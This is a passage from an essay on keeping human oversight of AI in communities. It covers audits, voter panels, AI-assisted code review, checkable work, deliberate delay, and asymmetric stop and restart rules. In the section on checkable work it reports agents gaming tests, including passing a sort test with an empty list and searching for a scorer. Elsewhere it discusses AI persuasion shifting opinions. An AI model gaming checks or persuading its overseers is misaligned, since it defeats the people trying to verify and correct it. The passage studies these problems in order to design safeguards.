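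It also gives people a reason to check their own work, which Ann and Ben lacked. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and deferred less to automation. Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at an AI company, and they would work only if the company actually stopped projects that failed them.

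A community can sample its voters too. In a randomly chosen panel of 101 people, if the other 100 are equally likely to vote either way, each member has about an 8% chance of casting the deciding vote. If a member has $1,000 at stake, that chance is worth about $80, which might justify an evening's reading. Panels like this give members a reason to be informed, which partly answers the objection that people choose rules badly. But anyone who wants to sway the result has to persuade only 51 people, so the members would need some protection from outside contact while they deliberate.

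### Machines that help the reviewer

Most programmers already use AI to review code as well as to write it. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand a proposed change or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. When an AI had posted comments on changes they were reviewing, 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid. These figures are self-reported, and people tend to overstate how carefully they check.

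Ranking changes by risk can greatly increase the number of dangerous ones that people review. Suppose 100 of 10,000 changes are dangerous, and people have time to review 500. If they choose at random, they will see about 5 of the dangerous ones. If a program ranks the changes by risk and puts 80 of the dangerous ones in the top 500, they will see all 80.

If the same model wrote the changes and ranked them, correlated errors could keep the other 20 hidden. Reviewers should use a different model for the ranking where possible, and keep some of their time for changes that it rates as safe. With these precautions, machine help is a good way to handle the volume of changes. It doesn't help with badly chosen rules, and it could make matters worse if the people in charge only ever read the assistant's summary.

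### Work that is easy to check

Some answers are hard to find but easy to verify. Finding by hand which two numbers multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 is right. Similarly, mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language and have a small, well-tested program check every step, so readers don't have to rely on the author's ability or honesty.

Where people can check a machine's work, the limits of human rationality need not cap the result, because the group can know things that none of its human members could have worked out. A collective can make more of its work checkable by requiring, for example, a source for each claim or a test for each piece of code.

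The check still has to test for the right thing. A program that is supposed to sort a list can pass a test of whether its output is in order by returning an empty list. An agent under pressure to pass will tend to find such gaps, as OpenAI's agents tried to do when they went looking for the scorer in July. People write the tests, so easy checking shifts part of the problem from judging answers to deciding what to test. Many safety decisions also have no quick test, since nobody can verify in a minute that a new model won't misbehave next year.

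### Slower decisions when more is at stake

Delay is the most useful safeguard against persuasion by machines. The AI lost its lead over expert debaters when it had to write at their speed, and most of its effect on opinions faded within months. A community could limit how much each participant may post in a debate about its rules, wait before a vote takes effect, and hold a second vote some months later. Any change that gives machines more freedom could require a two-thirds majority in both votes.

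None of this makes people immune to persuasion, since even the slower AI moved opinions by nearly 10 points, as the coached debaters did. A wait of a few weeks may also be too short for the effect to fade. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024) that the effect of conversations with an AI on those beliefs hadn't faded after two months. A machine that talks to the same people every day could renew its effect as fast as it wears off. Most people who use AI systems talk to them repeatedly, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the questions that still need research.

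Delay also gives reviewers time to check difficult work, but a collective shouldn't delay every decision. Minor changes such as spelling corrections don't need months of review, and waiting even six minutes to stop an attack could be disastrous. It makes sense to let one person stop an agent at once but to require several people, and some time, to restart it or loosen its rules, because a mistaken stop usually loses only some work and a mistaken release may be impossible to undo.
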